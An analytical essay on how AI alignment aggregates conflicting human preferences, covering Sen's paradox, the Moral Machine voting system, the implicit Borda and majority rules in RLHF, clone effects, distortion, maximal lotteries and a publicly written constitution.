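Prude would most like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it than have nobody do so. Each should be free to decide whether to read it, so Prude's preferences rule out "Prude reads it" and Lewd's rule out "nobody reads it". But both prefer that Prude read it rather than Lewd, so the Pareto condition rules out "Lewd reads it", and no option is left.

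Kevin Baum and Slavkovik think Sen's condition matters for phones, wearables and household robots. Someone who considers nudity intrinsically wrong may want their own phone to block it. If a phone company applied a majority's idea of acceptable pictures to every phone, it would override that person on a private matter.

If Prude and Lewd each have a phone, their quarrel recurs when the company asks whose phone should show a certain picture. It seems sensible to give each of them control over their own phone and disregard what they want for the other's. The picture then appears only on Lewd's phone, although both would rather it appeared only on Prude's. This breaks the Pareto condition, but I suspect few people would mind, because the preferences the company ignored were about somebody else's phone.

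This works less well for machines that people share. A car's speed affects the people beside the road as well as its passengers, and a family tablet belongs to no one person. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik suggest that individuals may sometimes deserve a veto even over shared systems, as a doctor might over a triage tool. Someone has to decide which matters to reserve for individuals before anyone can apply the rule.

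Sen's theorem doesn't support Mishra's further conclusion that any AI system trained on pooled human feedback will be misaligned with every user in some respect. The theorem shows that no rule can both respect two people's private choices and satisfy the Pareto condition for every possible set of preferences. If people care mainly about their own phones, the conflict need never arise. Mishra's proposal to build separate systems for particular groups of users may still be good where their private preferences differ.

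### A system on which all reasonable rules agree

The choice of rule seems not to matter in the voting system that some of the Moral Machine's creators helped to build. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2018) used 18,254,285 forced choices that 1,303,778 people had made on the Moral Machine website. They intended the system for dilemmas that remain when a car has no technical way to avoid a crash and the law does not settle what it should do.

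The system has four steps. The first is to collect people's choices between pairs of outcomes. The second is to learn a model of each voter. An outcome x is a list of 23 numbers, which record how many of each of the 20 characters would die, how many would die in total, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally. Voter i has a list of weights βᵢ, one for each number, and the chance that this voter picks x over another outcome z is

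Φ(βᵢ · (x − z))

Here βᵢ · (x − z) is the difference between the two outcomes' weighted scores, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns that difference into the probability that the voter picks x. If the scores are equal, the voter is equally likely to pick either outcome. The more x's score exceeds z's, the closer the probability gets to 1. The computer searches for the weights that make the voter's actual choices most probable.

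In the third step, the system averages everyone's weights:

β̄ = (1/N) Σ βᵢ

In the fourth step, the car scores each available outcome with the average weights and picks the one with the highest score. The researchers average the weights in advance because running 1.3 million models would take too long when a car is about to crash.

This description includes no voting rule, but Noothigattu and colleagues prove that a voting rule would make the same choice as the car. The averaged model is partly random, so it produces different rankings of the outcomes with different probabilities, and they treat these rankings as the ballots of an electorate. Any voting rule will then choose the outcome with the highest average score, or at least tie it for first place, if the rule treats voters alike (anonymity), treats options alike (neutrality), and never makes an option lose because people moved it up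 their rankings (monotonicity). The Borda count and many other common rules meet these conditions. Instant runoff can violate monotonicity, but apart from ties it would pick the same outcome here.

The proof depends on an idea called swap-dominance. Take any ranking σ that places a above b, and let σᵃᵇ be the same ranking with a and b exchanged. Let π(σ) be the share of voters who hold σ. Then a swap-dominates b if

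π(σ) ≥ π(σᵃᵇ) for every ranking σ that places a above b

In any group of people who put all the other options in the same places, at least as many rank a above b as rank b above a. A rule that treats the options alike therefore gives no reason to prefer b.

This is a demanding condition, and the hospital's 23 ballots do not meet it. To test whether A swap-dominates B, one compares three pairs of rankings:

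| A above B | Voters | A and B exchanged | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 4 | BAC | 0 |
| ACB | 4 | BCA | 9 |
| CAB | 4 | CBA | 2 |

A does not swap-dominate B, because the condition fails in the middle row. B does not swap-dominate A either, because the reverse condition fails in the other two rows. No reply swap-dominates any other, so the theorem does not apply to the hospital.

The theorem does apply to the averaged model, because that model has just one score for each outcome and adds the same amount of randomness to each. The outcome with the higher score is therefore always more likely to take the better of any two places. Real voters can disagree in patterns that no single set of scores would produce, as the 23 people do. Averaging removes those patterns before the theorem is used, so the rules' agreement about the averaged model doesn't show that they would agree about the 1.3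 million people's own answers.

Averaging is itself an aggregation rule, and it can conflict with a vote. Suppose a car must kill either a passenger or a pedestrian. Sixty voters favour the passenger with a weight of 1, and forty favour the pedestrian with a weight of 2. If weights for the pedestrian count as negative, the average is (60 − 80)/100 = −0.2, so the car saves the pedestrian. But by the model's probabilities, about 51 of the 100 would vote to save the passenger.

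The example also shows that the system gets around Arrow's theorem by comparing how strongly people feel. It infers this only from their clicks, and a person's weights are large if their clicks are very predictable. Averaging therefore treats predictable people as if they cared more. That may often be true, but a person might also answer unpredictably because both deaths seem terrible to them.

Noothigattu and colleagues compared the averaged model's choices in 3,000 dilemmas with those the Borda count would make from the individual models. The two agreed 98.2% of the time when there were two options, in which case the Borda count is just a majority vote, and 95.1% when there were ten. This is the best evidence in the paper that the choice of rule may matter little in practice.

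The 95.1% figure describes the modelled voters, however, and the models were based on little data. Each person made about 14 choices, and the system had to estimate 23 weights from them. In a simulation with only 10 weights per voter, the system found the right winner 84.3% of the time with 30 choices per voter, and 92.4% of the time with 100. The researchers could not run this test on the real data, because nobody knows what the 1.3 million people would have decided together. The 95.1% figure is also based on treating the Borda winner as the right answer, so it doesn't show whether other rules would have agreed with Borda.

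Other assumptions limit which opinions the system can represent. Because it adds up weights, it cannot represent the view that crossing illegally should count against an adult but not against a child. The researchers also considered grouping voters and using several models instead of one, which might be more accurate. But then their theory would no longer apply, and they would need another way to combine the models.

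The conditions that the theorem sets for a "reasonable" rule also exclude some serious moral positions. Someone might think that a car should swerve into people only if two thirds of voters favour it, because steering at someone is worse than failing to steer away. That rule violates neutrality. Someone else might want to give more weight to the people with most at stake, which violates anonymity.

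### What averaging does to minorities

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied how averaging affects people who disagree with the majority. They imagined a population of two groups, with the minority making up a share α. Within each group, everyone has the same preferences. An arrow of length 1 can represent each group's weights. When the angle between the two arrows is 0°, the groups agree about everything, and when it is 180°, they disagree about every pair of outcomes. The combined policy points in the direction of the average arrow.

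Feffer and colleagues calculated how often the minority gets its way when the groups disagree, assuming that dilemmas are spread evenly over all directions. The minority's share of wins is the angle between the average arrow and the majority's arrow, divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows. This is less than its share of the population, even if everyone answers honestly, and it falls as the groups' views diverge. A 30% minority wins about 26% of disputed cases when the arrows are at right angles, but only 12.5% when they are 150° apart.

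People can also gain by misreporting their views. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with ratings from 0 to 10. An evaluator thinks an answer deserves a 3 but expects two others to give it a 6. An honest rating would make the average 5, but a rating of 0 would make it 4, which is closer to the evaluator's own view.

When both groups in Feffer and colleagues' model exaggerate, the majority has the advantage. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that makes the average point exactly where the majority wants. If a 30% minority exaggerates as effectively as it can, the majority only has to turn its own arrow about 25° the other way. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every disputed case whenever the groups reach a stable position, in which neither would gain by changing its report. There is no stable position if the groups are almost directly opposed,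 which for a 30% minority begins when they are about 155° apart.

Feffer and colleagues' model is deliberately simple. It gives every arrow the same length, whereas Noothigattu and colleagues' system does not. In the example with the passenger and the pedestrian, the minority won because its weights were larger, so a minority with firm and predictable views could do better than Feffer and colleagues' figures suggest. The strategic results also assume that people can report their weights directly and know roughly what others think. Visitors to the Moral Machine were clicking on pictures on a website and had little reason to answer strategically, though they might do so if their answers were going to control real cars.

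Whether the majority is a tyrant under averaging depends on the standard of comparison. Feffer and colleagues consider two alternatives. One is to take the median of each weight instead of the average. In their setting this gives people no reason to lie, but the majority then wins every dispute even when everybody is honest. The other is random dictatorship, which picks one person by lot and follows that person's preferences. For a 30% minority, the rules compare as follows:

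| Rule | Disputes won at 90° | Disputes won at 150° |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote or median weights | 0% | 0% |
| Averaging, honest reports | 26% | 12.5% |
| Averaging, strategic reports | 0% | 0% |
| Random dictatorship, on average | 30% | 30% |

If fairness means winning in proportion to one's numbers, averaging honest answers is unfair to the minority, though less unfair than an ordinary majority vote. Random dictatorship is proportional and gives nobody a reason to lie, but Gibbard thought such methods unattractive because they leave too much to chance. Many people would surely object if a stranger drawn by lot decided whom every car should hit. Feffer and colleagues do not think a better formula will solve the problem by itself, and want people with conflicting values to have ways to debate and reconcile those values.

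### Food, kidneys and medical supplies

Designers of other systems have combined people's views differently. WeBuildAI, a project on allocating donated food, had volunteers at a non-profit organisation compare pairs of options. According to Feffer and colleagues, it learned a model from each person's comparisons and combined the results with the Borda count. Because the voting rule is explicit, a volunteer who dislikes it knows what to object to. The Borda count tends to help options that many people rank fairly high, whereas averaging weights can let a few people with large weights prevail. But the Borda count also rewards strategic ballots, as the two BCA voters showed.

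Freedman and colleagues asked 289 workers on Mechanical Turk which patients should have priority in kidney exchanges, where patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. They used the answers to estimate a weight for each type of patient. Noothigattu and colleagues point out that this method never applies a voting rule, because the answers are combined while the system learns the weights.

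The exchange first finds the matches that give kidneys to as many patients as possible, and uses the weights only to break ties between them. No way of combining the public's views can therefore reduce the number of transplants. That makes the choice of aggregation rule less important, but only because somebody had already decided that the number of transplants comes first. Most people would probably accept that decision.

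Johnston and colleagues studied how to allocate scarce medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. They used a rule based on minimax group regret, which picks the policy that minimizes the disappointment of the most disappointed group. A large majority's mild preference can easily lose under such a rule if it would badly disappoint a small group. Feffer and colleagues warn that groups may be able to manipulate this rule as well, presumably by exaggerating their disappointment.

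These systems do different jobs, so their designers didn't have to use the same rule. But different rules protect different people. A food charity that switched from the Borda count to minimax regret would give more protection to whichever group stood to lose most, even if no volunteer changed their mind about where the food should go.

### When the choice of rule is a moral one

Premise 2 of the relocation argument is that different ways of forming an aggregate view make the machine behave differently. For aggregation rules, this is true of the hospital's chatbot, but not of a two-option poll if the designer is choosing only among rules that reduce to a majority vote. For the Moral Machine's modelled voters, switching between averaging and the Borda count would change only a few decisions in a hundred. Those few may still deserve attention, since averaging and voting can give different results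 when a majority slightly prefers one option and a minority strongly prefers another.

According to premise 4, choosing among the ways is a moral matter and not merely a technical one. Arrow's theorem supports this only indirectly. It shows that no rule meets all five conditions, but a designer might have technical reasons for caring about some conditions more than others. A car that reverses its ranking of two outcomes whenever a third becomes available is arguably just badly engineered. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that their system avoids this fault, which is a point in its favour. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik insist that choosing a rule is a normative decision, yet they regard resistance to strategic voting as a relatively uncontroversial goal.

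Considerations like these can shorten the list of rules but are unlikely to reduce it to one. Noothigattu and colleagues averaged for speed, which is a good engineering reason, but the average still determines how much the strength of a minority's views counts against the size of the majority. The hospital could ask the 23 people to vote on the rule, but it would need a rule for counting those votes. Otherwise it has to decide for itself whether to give the reply that the fewest people rank last, the more popular of the two front runners, or the one that goes against the smallest majority.

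## Which voting rule is hidden in training on human preferences?

The hospital that consulted 23 people knew it had to choose a rule for combining their rankings, but developers who train a chatbot on human comparisons may not notice that they are using one. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, also works as a voting rule when the people giving the feedback disagree, although it looks like only a way of measuring how good answers are. Small technical decisions change which voting rule it is.

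### From comparisons to a chatbot

Training starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. The developer gives it a prompt x, such as a patient's question about the odds of survival, and has it write two answers. A person, called an annotator, picks the better one. The developer collects many such choices into a dataset of triples (x, y⁺, y⁻), where y⁺ is the answer the annotator preferred and y⁻ is the other.

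The developer then trains a reward model, which gives each answer a score r(x, y). The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, links scores to choices. For a given prompt, the probability that a person prefers y to z is

P(y ≻ z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Equal scores mean even odds, a lead of 1 means a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 3 means 95%. Training looks for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most probable, by minimising the loss

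−Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Finally, the developer trains the chatbot to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. If this training succeeds completely, the chatbot gives each answer with a probability proportional to

π₀(y | x) · exp(β r(x, y))

where π₀ is the starting model and β determines how hard the training pushes. Small differences in score can matter a great deal here. Suppose the starting model was equally likely to give either of two answers, and one scores 0.3 higher. The trained chatbot will choose it over the other 57% of the time if β is 1, and 95% of the time if β is 10. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut that skips the separate reward model, leads to the same result in the idealised analysis of Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*.

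*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that all the leading laboratories use reinforcement learning from human feedback. But the company statements it cites date from around 2023, so they are weak evidence of how laboratories train models in late 2026. Comparisons are also only one part of training. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* explains that most other training after the first stage relies on some notion of a correct answer, such as a passing test, and that developers use preferences when there is no right answer. The results about voting apply only where developers still fit one set of scores to many people's comparisons.

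### The Borda count in disguise

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each answer has one true score and that people choose the lower-scoring answer only by chance. That is reasonable if they are judging which of two boxes is heavier. If they disagree because they value different things, there may be no scores that fit everyone's choices, and training finds the closest fit. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains which answers then score highest.

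Suppose the developer has unlimited comparisons and can give each answer any score at all. Let D(y) be the probability of drawing answer y when picking answers to compare. The Borda score of y is the probability that a random person prefers it to a randomly drawn answer z:

Borda(y) = E_z[P(y ≻ z)]

This is the Borda count turned into an average. The theorem says that the best-fitting reward model ranks answers exactly by their Borda scores.

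The proof is short. At the minimum of the loss, its derivative with respect to each score r(y) must be zero:

D(y) · E_z[σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)] = 0

D(y) is positive, so the average must be zero, which means that

Borda(y) = E_z[σ(r(y) − r(z))]

The right-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every answer, so one answer has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

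The mathematician Ernst Zermelo derived the key equation in 1929, in a paper on scoring tournaments. Siththaranjan and colleagues restated the theorem for language models in 2024. The theorem suggests that standard training favours answers that many people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) gives this as one reason why a chatbot can feel like "the safe average". This explanation is plausible, but it is a prediction from the mathematics, and deliberate safety training could also make answers bland.

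The theorem also concerns only the people who gave the feedback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that if these people are an unrepresentative group of contractors, the chatbot optimises "an implicit aggregation rule, not society's preferences".

### How a clumsy paraphrase can win the vote

Suppose the hospital now trains its chatbot on comparisons between answers. Answer A gives the frightened patient the figure, and answer B suggests talking to a doctor first. Sixty percent of the annotators prefer A, and the rest prefer B. If these are the only two answers, A gets the higher score.

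The developer then adds answer C, a clumsier wording of B. The 60% rank the answers A, B, C, and the 40% rank them B, C, A. The table gives the share of annotators who prefer the answer in each row to the answer in each column.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 |

B now has the highest average because it beats C, a worse version of B. If the developer compares all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. These scores imply that 58% of people prefer B to A, although 60% actually prefer A to B.

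When several annotators have judged the same pair, developers often clean the data before training by keeping the majority's choice and discarding the other labels as noise. Halpern and colleagues find this practice in many prominent systems. After cleaning, A always beats B and C, and B always beats C. The averages become 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C, so A wins again. Training now follows the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win.

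The 60% get their way if the developer cleans the data, and the 40% get theirs if not, even though no annotator has changed their mind. An engineer who adds the cleaning step may be thinking only about noise, much as the engineer who polled car owners was thinking only about cost. The 60% would rank B last if C were not an option, which weakens the defence one could make of B that nobody ranks it last.

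Developers often have no majority label to keep, because having several people judge each pair is expensive. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, note that each pair usually gets at most one label, so each labelled pair looks unanimous, as it would if the developer had kept only the majority's choice. They prove that training on such labels gives the highest score to any answer that beats all the others, and think this helps to explain why RLHF works well despite violating so many principles of voting theory. They also call the match with majority rule largely incidental, because it results from saving money on labels.

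But the labels depend on who happened to judge each pair. If a different random annotator judges each of the hospital's three pairs, A beats both rivals with a probability of 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. B beats both with a probability of 40%, since 40% of annotators prefer it to A and everyone prefers it to C. In the remaining 24% of cases the labels form a circle. So A, the majority's favourite, is slightly less likely than B to beat both other options. In practice a reward model learns from similar answers to many prompts, which reduces the role of chance but probably brings back some of the Borda count's averaging.

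*Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) treats each comparison as a separate yes-or-no vote. Qiu proves that, with enough data, following the majority comes close to maximising how often the system agrees with a random person on a random question. This is a respectable aim, but it gives a mild preference as much weight as a strong one. Limits like those in Arrow's theorem apply once a question has three or more possible answers.

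### Weighting the near-copies

B and C are clones, because every annotator ranks them next to each other. The hospital could leave C out, but near-copies are hard to avoid when a language model writes the answers. It tends to produce the same few answers in many wordings, and how many of these reach the annotators depends on the model and the developer's filters, not on what anybody prefers.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, tested the effect with the prompt "Describe Paris". They had one language model write the descriptions and play three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original descriptions gave romance the highest average score. When the researchers added near-copies of some descriptions, art scored highest. They draw no conclusion about how common the problem is in real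 training data.

Their repair gives less weight to answers that closely resemble other answers. They represent each answer as a point in space using an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes from the text. An answer's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other answer, so a near-copy mostly takes weight from its original. Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding a close enough copy barely changes the scores. In the Paris test, the weighted version gave the three topics roughly the same scores with and without the copies.

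The weighting would not necessarily restore A in the hospital's case. Suppose the embedding puts B and C side by side and far from A, so that A gets half the weight and the other two a quarter each. If a comparison of an answer with itself counts as a tie, A's weighted average is 0.55 and B's is 0.575, so B still wins. The proof assumes that people are almost evenly split between near-identical answers, but everyone here prefers B to C, its clumsier version. The weights raise the share of annotators who must prefer B to C for B to win from more than 80% to more than 90%.

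The repair also requires a measure of similarity, as Halpern and colleagues acknowledge. "Two thirds of patients survive" and "a third of patients die" convey the same fact, but a frightened patient may take them very differently. The embedding determines whether they count as one answer or two, and how much weight each gets. A developer who picks an embedding because it is cheap or popular is still deciding which differences between answers matter.

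### Reversing a unanimous preference

The Borda theorem assumes that each answer can be scored independently of the others. A real reward model also has to score answers that nobody has judged, so it relies on features that answers share, and changing one answer's score changes the scores of others. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove that this can make the model reverse a preference that every annotator holds.

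They study reward models that score an answer by a weighted sum of its features. Here is a small example based on their proof. Three answers have the features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), and each has a near-copy, at (1.99, 1), (0.99, 1) and (−0.01, 0.005). The annotators rank all six by their own weighted sums. Sixty per cent give the two features weights of 1 and 4, and forty per cent give them weights of −1 and 0. Both groups score the third near-copy at 0.01 and its original at 0, so everyone prefers the near-copy. But when the developer fits a single Bradley-Terry model to all the comparisons, its weights are about 0.27 and 0.01. The model then scores the near-copy at about −0.003 and ranks it below the original.

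This happens because the two answers differ so little that ranking them correctly hardly reduces the loss. The answers the groups disagree about differ much more in their features, so they dominate the fit. Averaging the annotators' own weights, as the Moral Machine's voting system did, cannot reverse a unanimous preference, but it requires estimating each person's weights separately.

Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. Their proof uses carefully arranged answers and a simple kind of reward model, though *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) extends the result to richer models. Ge and colleagues also prove that reducing the labels to majority votes does not help, since any rule that uses only the majority's verdicts can reverse a unanimous preference if the scores must be weighted sums.

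One proposed rule first excludes every ranking that reverses a unanimous preference, then ranks the answers by how many majority contests each wins, as far as the features allow. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents another algorithm, which produced fewer reversals than Bradley-Terry training on both synthetic and real data.

Almost no one would defend accidentally overruling a unanimous group, so preventing it looks like an engineering problem. Deciding what the system should do when people disagree is a moral choice. Ge and colleagues' rule counts how many majority contests each option wins, so it would follow the hospital's 60% wherever the features permit.

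### What comparisons leave out

Like a ranking, a comparison does not show how strongly a person feels. Suppose each answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each person, and a person picks one answer over another with probability σ(5d), where d is how much more they value it. Someone for whom d is 1 will pick the answer they value more 99% of the time, and someone for whom d is 0.1 will do so 62% of the time. Now suppose 20% of people value one answer at 1 and another at 0, while the other 80% value the first at 0 and the second at 0.1. Their comparisons split almost evenly, but the first answer is worth 0.2 on average and the second only 0.08. If each person makes just one comparison, more data will not reveal the difference.

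Gölz and colleagues measure this loss by distortion, the largest possible ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value a method achieves. Their bounds depend on η, which describes how reliably people pick the answer they value more and was 5 in the example. With one comparison from each person and many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below about η/2, at least when η is large. The Borda count's distortion grows at least in proportion to η and at most in proportion to η². When η is 5, no method can guarantee a distortion below about 2.5, and the Borda count's is never above about 6.4.

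Gölz and colleagues found that the penalty for drifting from the starting model can make the distortion of standard training grow exponentially with η. In a later paper, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace this growth to a mismatch between the answers that people compare and the answers that the starting model tends to give. Without a mismatch, a version of standard training that caps the rewards comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. Developers can therefore limit the distortion by having annotators compare the starting model's own answers. All these results describe worst cases, so they do not show how much value real chatbots lose.

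They also take average value as the goal, which not everyone would accept. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everybody with an answer worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. A utilitarian would be indifferent. Someone who cares about equality would prefer the first answer, and so would someone who uses Nash welfare, which multiplies people's values together. With two people, the product is 4 for the first answer and 3 for the second.

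When people compare these two answers, half choose each. The result would look the same if nobody cared which answer they got. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons from each person can be enough to distinguish divided preferences from indifference under mild conditions. Asking people to pick the best of three answers or recording how long they take to decide can also help. Better data would let a developer pursue total welfare or a more equal distribution, but the developer would still have to choose between them.

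### Lotteries

Another response is to stop scoring answers. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reflect all three preferences. A maximal lottery instead gives each answer a probability, set so that people do not on balance prefer the answers drawn from any other lottery.

The 23 people the hospital first consulted had circular preferences of this kind. Given the sizes of their majorities, of every eleven patients the maximal lottery on average refers seven to a doctor, gives three the figure and asks one whether they want a number. Asking won the Borda count, but it is the least common reply under the lottery.

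Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to a whole chatbot. The developer trains the chatbot against versions of itself until no rival chatbot would give answers that people prefer more than half the time. Gölz and colleagues prove that this method achieves the lowest distortion any method can guarantee, even with the penalty for drifting. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* cautions that some of the work connecting training methods to voting rules is not yet settled practice.

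If a hospital uses a lottery, two patients with the same illness and the same question may get different replies by chance. Some people will think this respects an unresolved disagreement, and others that it treats patients carelessly. When one answer beats each of the others by a majority, the lottery always chooses it. In the example with the paraphrase, it would always choose A, and the 40% would never get the reply they prefer. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, use the same pattern of preferences, with colours as the answers, and regard the Borda winner as the counterintuitive result. But Xiao and colleagues think that always following a 60% majority may be unfair to the rest. They suggest that when 60% prefer one of two answers, the chatbot should give it 60% of the time.

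### Choosing the rule openly

Conitzer and colleagues call the aggregation in standard training "rather intransparent or flawed". In one alternative, reinforcement learning from collective feedback, several people rank the same answers, a voting rule combines their rankings, and the reward model learns from the collective ranking. The rule is then explicit enough to argue about, as in the project on donated food.

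Somebody still has to pick the rule, and the hospital's 23 ballots produced three different winners under three respectable rules. The method also needs several people to judge each set of answers, so a developer with a fixed budget must choose between collecting more opinions on each question and covering more questions. The reward model also has to extend the collective rankings to answers that nobody has ranked, so the finished chatbot may not follow the rule even if it was chosen openly.

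### Are most comparisons just about quality?

Developers could reply that these problems rarely matter, because annotators mostly choose between a clear explanation and a muddled one, or between working code and broken code. Halpern and colleagues accept that the method has worked well on tasks where people largely agree. If everybody ranks the answers in the same order, the Borda count, majority labels and maximal lotteries all choose the same winner. Treating dissent as noise is also sensible when the dissenter has misread the question.

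How far this reply succeeds depends on how often annotators disagree, and why. Working code is a poor example for the developers' case, since they can test code without asking anyone's opinion. In RLHF Book, the typical questions for preference data are which poem is better, which explanation is clearer and which tone is kinder. As developers use automatic checks for more of the questions that have a right answer, more of the remaining comparisons will concern taste and value. Kindness is a form of quality, but the hospital's annotators disagree about whether it is kind to tell a frightened patient the odds.

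The usual training data does not show which disagreements are mistakes and which reflect different values. A developer could first sort the prompts, then use majority labels for grammar and arithmetic and a more careful method for medicine, politics and religion. This would probably be an improvement, but somebody would have to decide which group the patient's question belongs in.

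## Does a charter written with the public settle what the machine does?

The hospital could also ask people what principles its chatbot should follow, rather than which reply a frightened patient should get. People who disagree about mentioning the odds of survival may well agree that a chatbot should be truthful and kind. Outsiders can read and criticise a list of principles much more easily than a million comparisons. But the chatbot still has to reply to the patient, and the most truthful reply may not be the kindest.

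### Training on written principles

Researchers at Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, introduced constitutional training in 2022. The developer writes a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model does much of the judging that human annotators do in ordinary training on preferences. In the first phase, the model answers a prompt, criticises its answer using a principle and rewrites it. The developer then trains the model on the rewritten answers. In the second phase, a model compares two answers and picks the one that fits a principle better. The developer trains the reward model on these choices in place of annotators' choices.

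Each time the model revises or compares answers, it "pulls one of these principles" from the list, according to an explanation by Anthropic quoted in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025). Suppose the hospital's constitution has three principles: choose the more truthful reply, choose the less frightening one, and choose the one that sends the patient to other sources. When the model compares giving the figure with suggesting a doctor, the first principle favours the figure and the other two favour the doctor. If each principle is equally likely to come up, the model will choose the doctor in two comparisons out of three. If somebody adds a second principle about truth in different words, it will choose each reply half the time. The principles work rather like votes, so an idea counts for more if it appears in several wordings.

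### A constitution from a thousand Americans

The best-documented attempt to have the public write such a list is a joint project of Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers collected principles from American adults and trained a model on them. They trained a second model the same way on Anthropic's own constitution, so that any difference between the two would come from the principles. They also listed the decisions they had to make and described many as subjective.

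| Stage | Outcome | Who decided | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,002 US adults familiar with generative AI | researchers | poor-quality answers in pilots without this filter |
| Seed statements | 21 examples | researchers | to show people what to write |
| Statements and votes | 1,127 statements, 38,252 votes | participants | their own views |
| Moderation | 275 statements left | researchers | criteria set beforehand |
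| Selection | consensus score of about 0.723 or more | participants' votes, under the researchers' rule | agreement across groups, and the length of Anthropic's list |
| Rewording | 75 principles | researchers | to remove repetition and fit the training format |
| Trade-offs in training | no order of priority | the model | left for future work |
| Evaluation | standard tests and paid raters | researchers | tests in common use |

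Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements. They had to vote on at least 30 statements before they could add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 because people in pilot studies without examples were often confused about what to propose. The researchers thought these statements probably hadn't changed the result much, since only the first few voters were especially likely to see them.

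Yet nine of the 21 seeds are in the finished constitution, mostly in very similar words. Five of those nine came from Anthropic's own constitution, which supplied seven seeds in all. Participants did vote for the nine, and other seeds, such as those on free speech and obedience, were left out. But few people would bring up torture and slavery unprompted if asked how a chatbot should behave. Huang and colleagues found that the two constitutions share roughly half their ideas, and some of that overlap probably comes from the seeds.

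The researchers removed three quarters of the statements during moderation. They deleted duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and statements they considered irrelevant, and rewrote others to keep them. They deleted "The AI should report illegal activity" on the grounds that the model could not report anything. That is a technical reason, but for a system that can send emails, the same deletion would settle the moral question of whether it should inform on its users.

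To select among the remaining statements, Polis first sorted the participants by how they had voted, and found two groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. Each statement s then received a score for group-aware consensus:

GAC(s) = P(agree | larger group) × P(agree | smaller group)

Suppose 95% of the larger group and 75% of the smaller one agree with a statement. About 88% of all participants support it, but it scores only 0.71 and fails. A statement that 86% of each group supports has slightly less support overall, but it scores 0.74 and passes. To protect smaller groups from the majority, the rule gives each of their members' votes more influence. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as a kind of majority rule. That is right in that no principle can pass with only minority support, but the threshold is much stricter than a majority.

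The threshold of 0.723 came from the length of Anthropic's constitution. The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in it and took the public's highest-scoring statements until they also had 95. They wanted the two models to be comparable and worried that a list of a very different length might disrupt the training. If Anthropic's list had contained 50 ideas, the public's would have been about as short and would have left out many widely supported statements.

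Filtering for consensus removes guidance on the questions that divide people. Participants considered one statement that the AI should put the common good before individual rights, and another that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare. Neither won enough support across the two groups. The AI will still answer a user who asks whether to stay home with a mild infection, and its answer may well lean towards one of these views.

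Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and turned them into instructions for comparing answers. They tried to change as little as possible, but the new format changed the meaning of some statements. One seed statement read "The AI should never provide information unless it's very confident about its validity". It became an instruction to choose the response least likely to provide information without that confidence. The instruction only ranks answers, so if both are uncertain, the model rewards the less uncertain one, even though the original statement forbids both.

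The merging was also meant to stop repetition from giving an idea extra weight. Anthropic's constitution, for example, uses the word "harmless" six times. But nine of the public's 75 principles still mention truth, honesty, facts or misinformation, and only one mentions disability. If the model draws principles at random, truth comes up nine times as often as disability. Participants may well think truth matters more, but nobody asked them how much more. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they gave no extra weight to the principles people care about most, and that they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

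### What the finished model did

The model trained on the public's constitution performed about as well as the other model on general knowledge (72.3% against 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% against 85.2%). It showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested, including disability. On political survey questions, its answers matched those of every political group less closely, by 2 to 3 percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often.

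The wording of a charter can therefore affect behaviour. A later toy experiment at Anthropic supports this. Researchers trained models on different written specifications and then on identical examples of cheese preferences. The models then showed different values on subjects such as art and transport, each in line with its specification.

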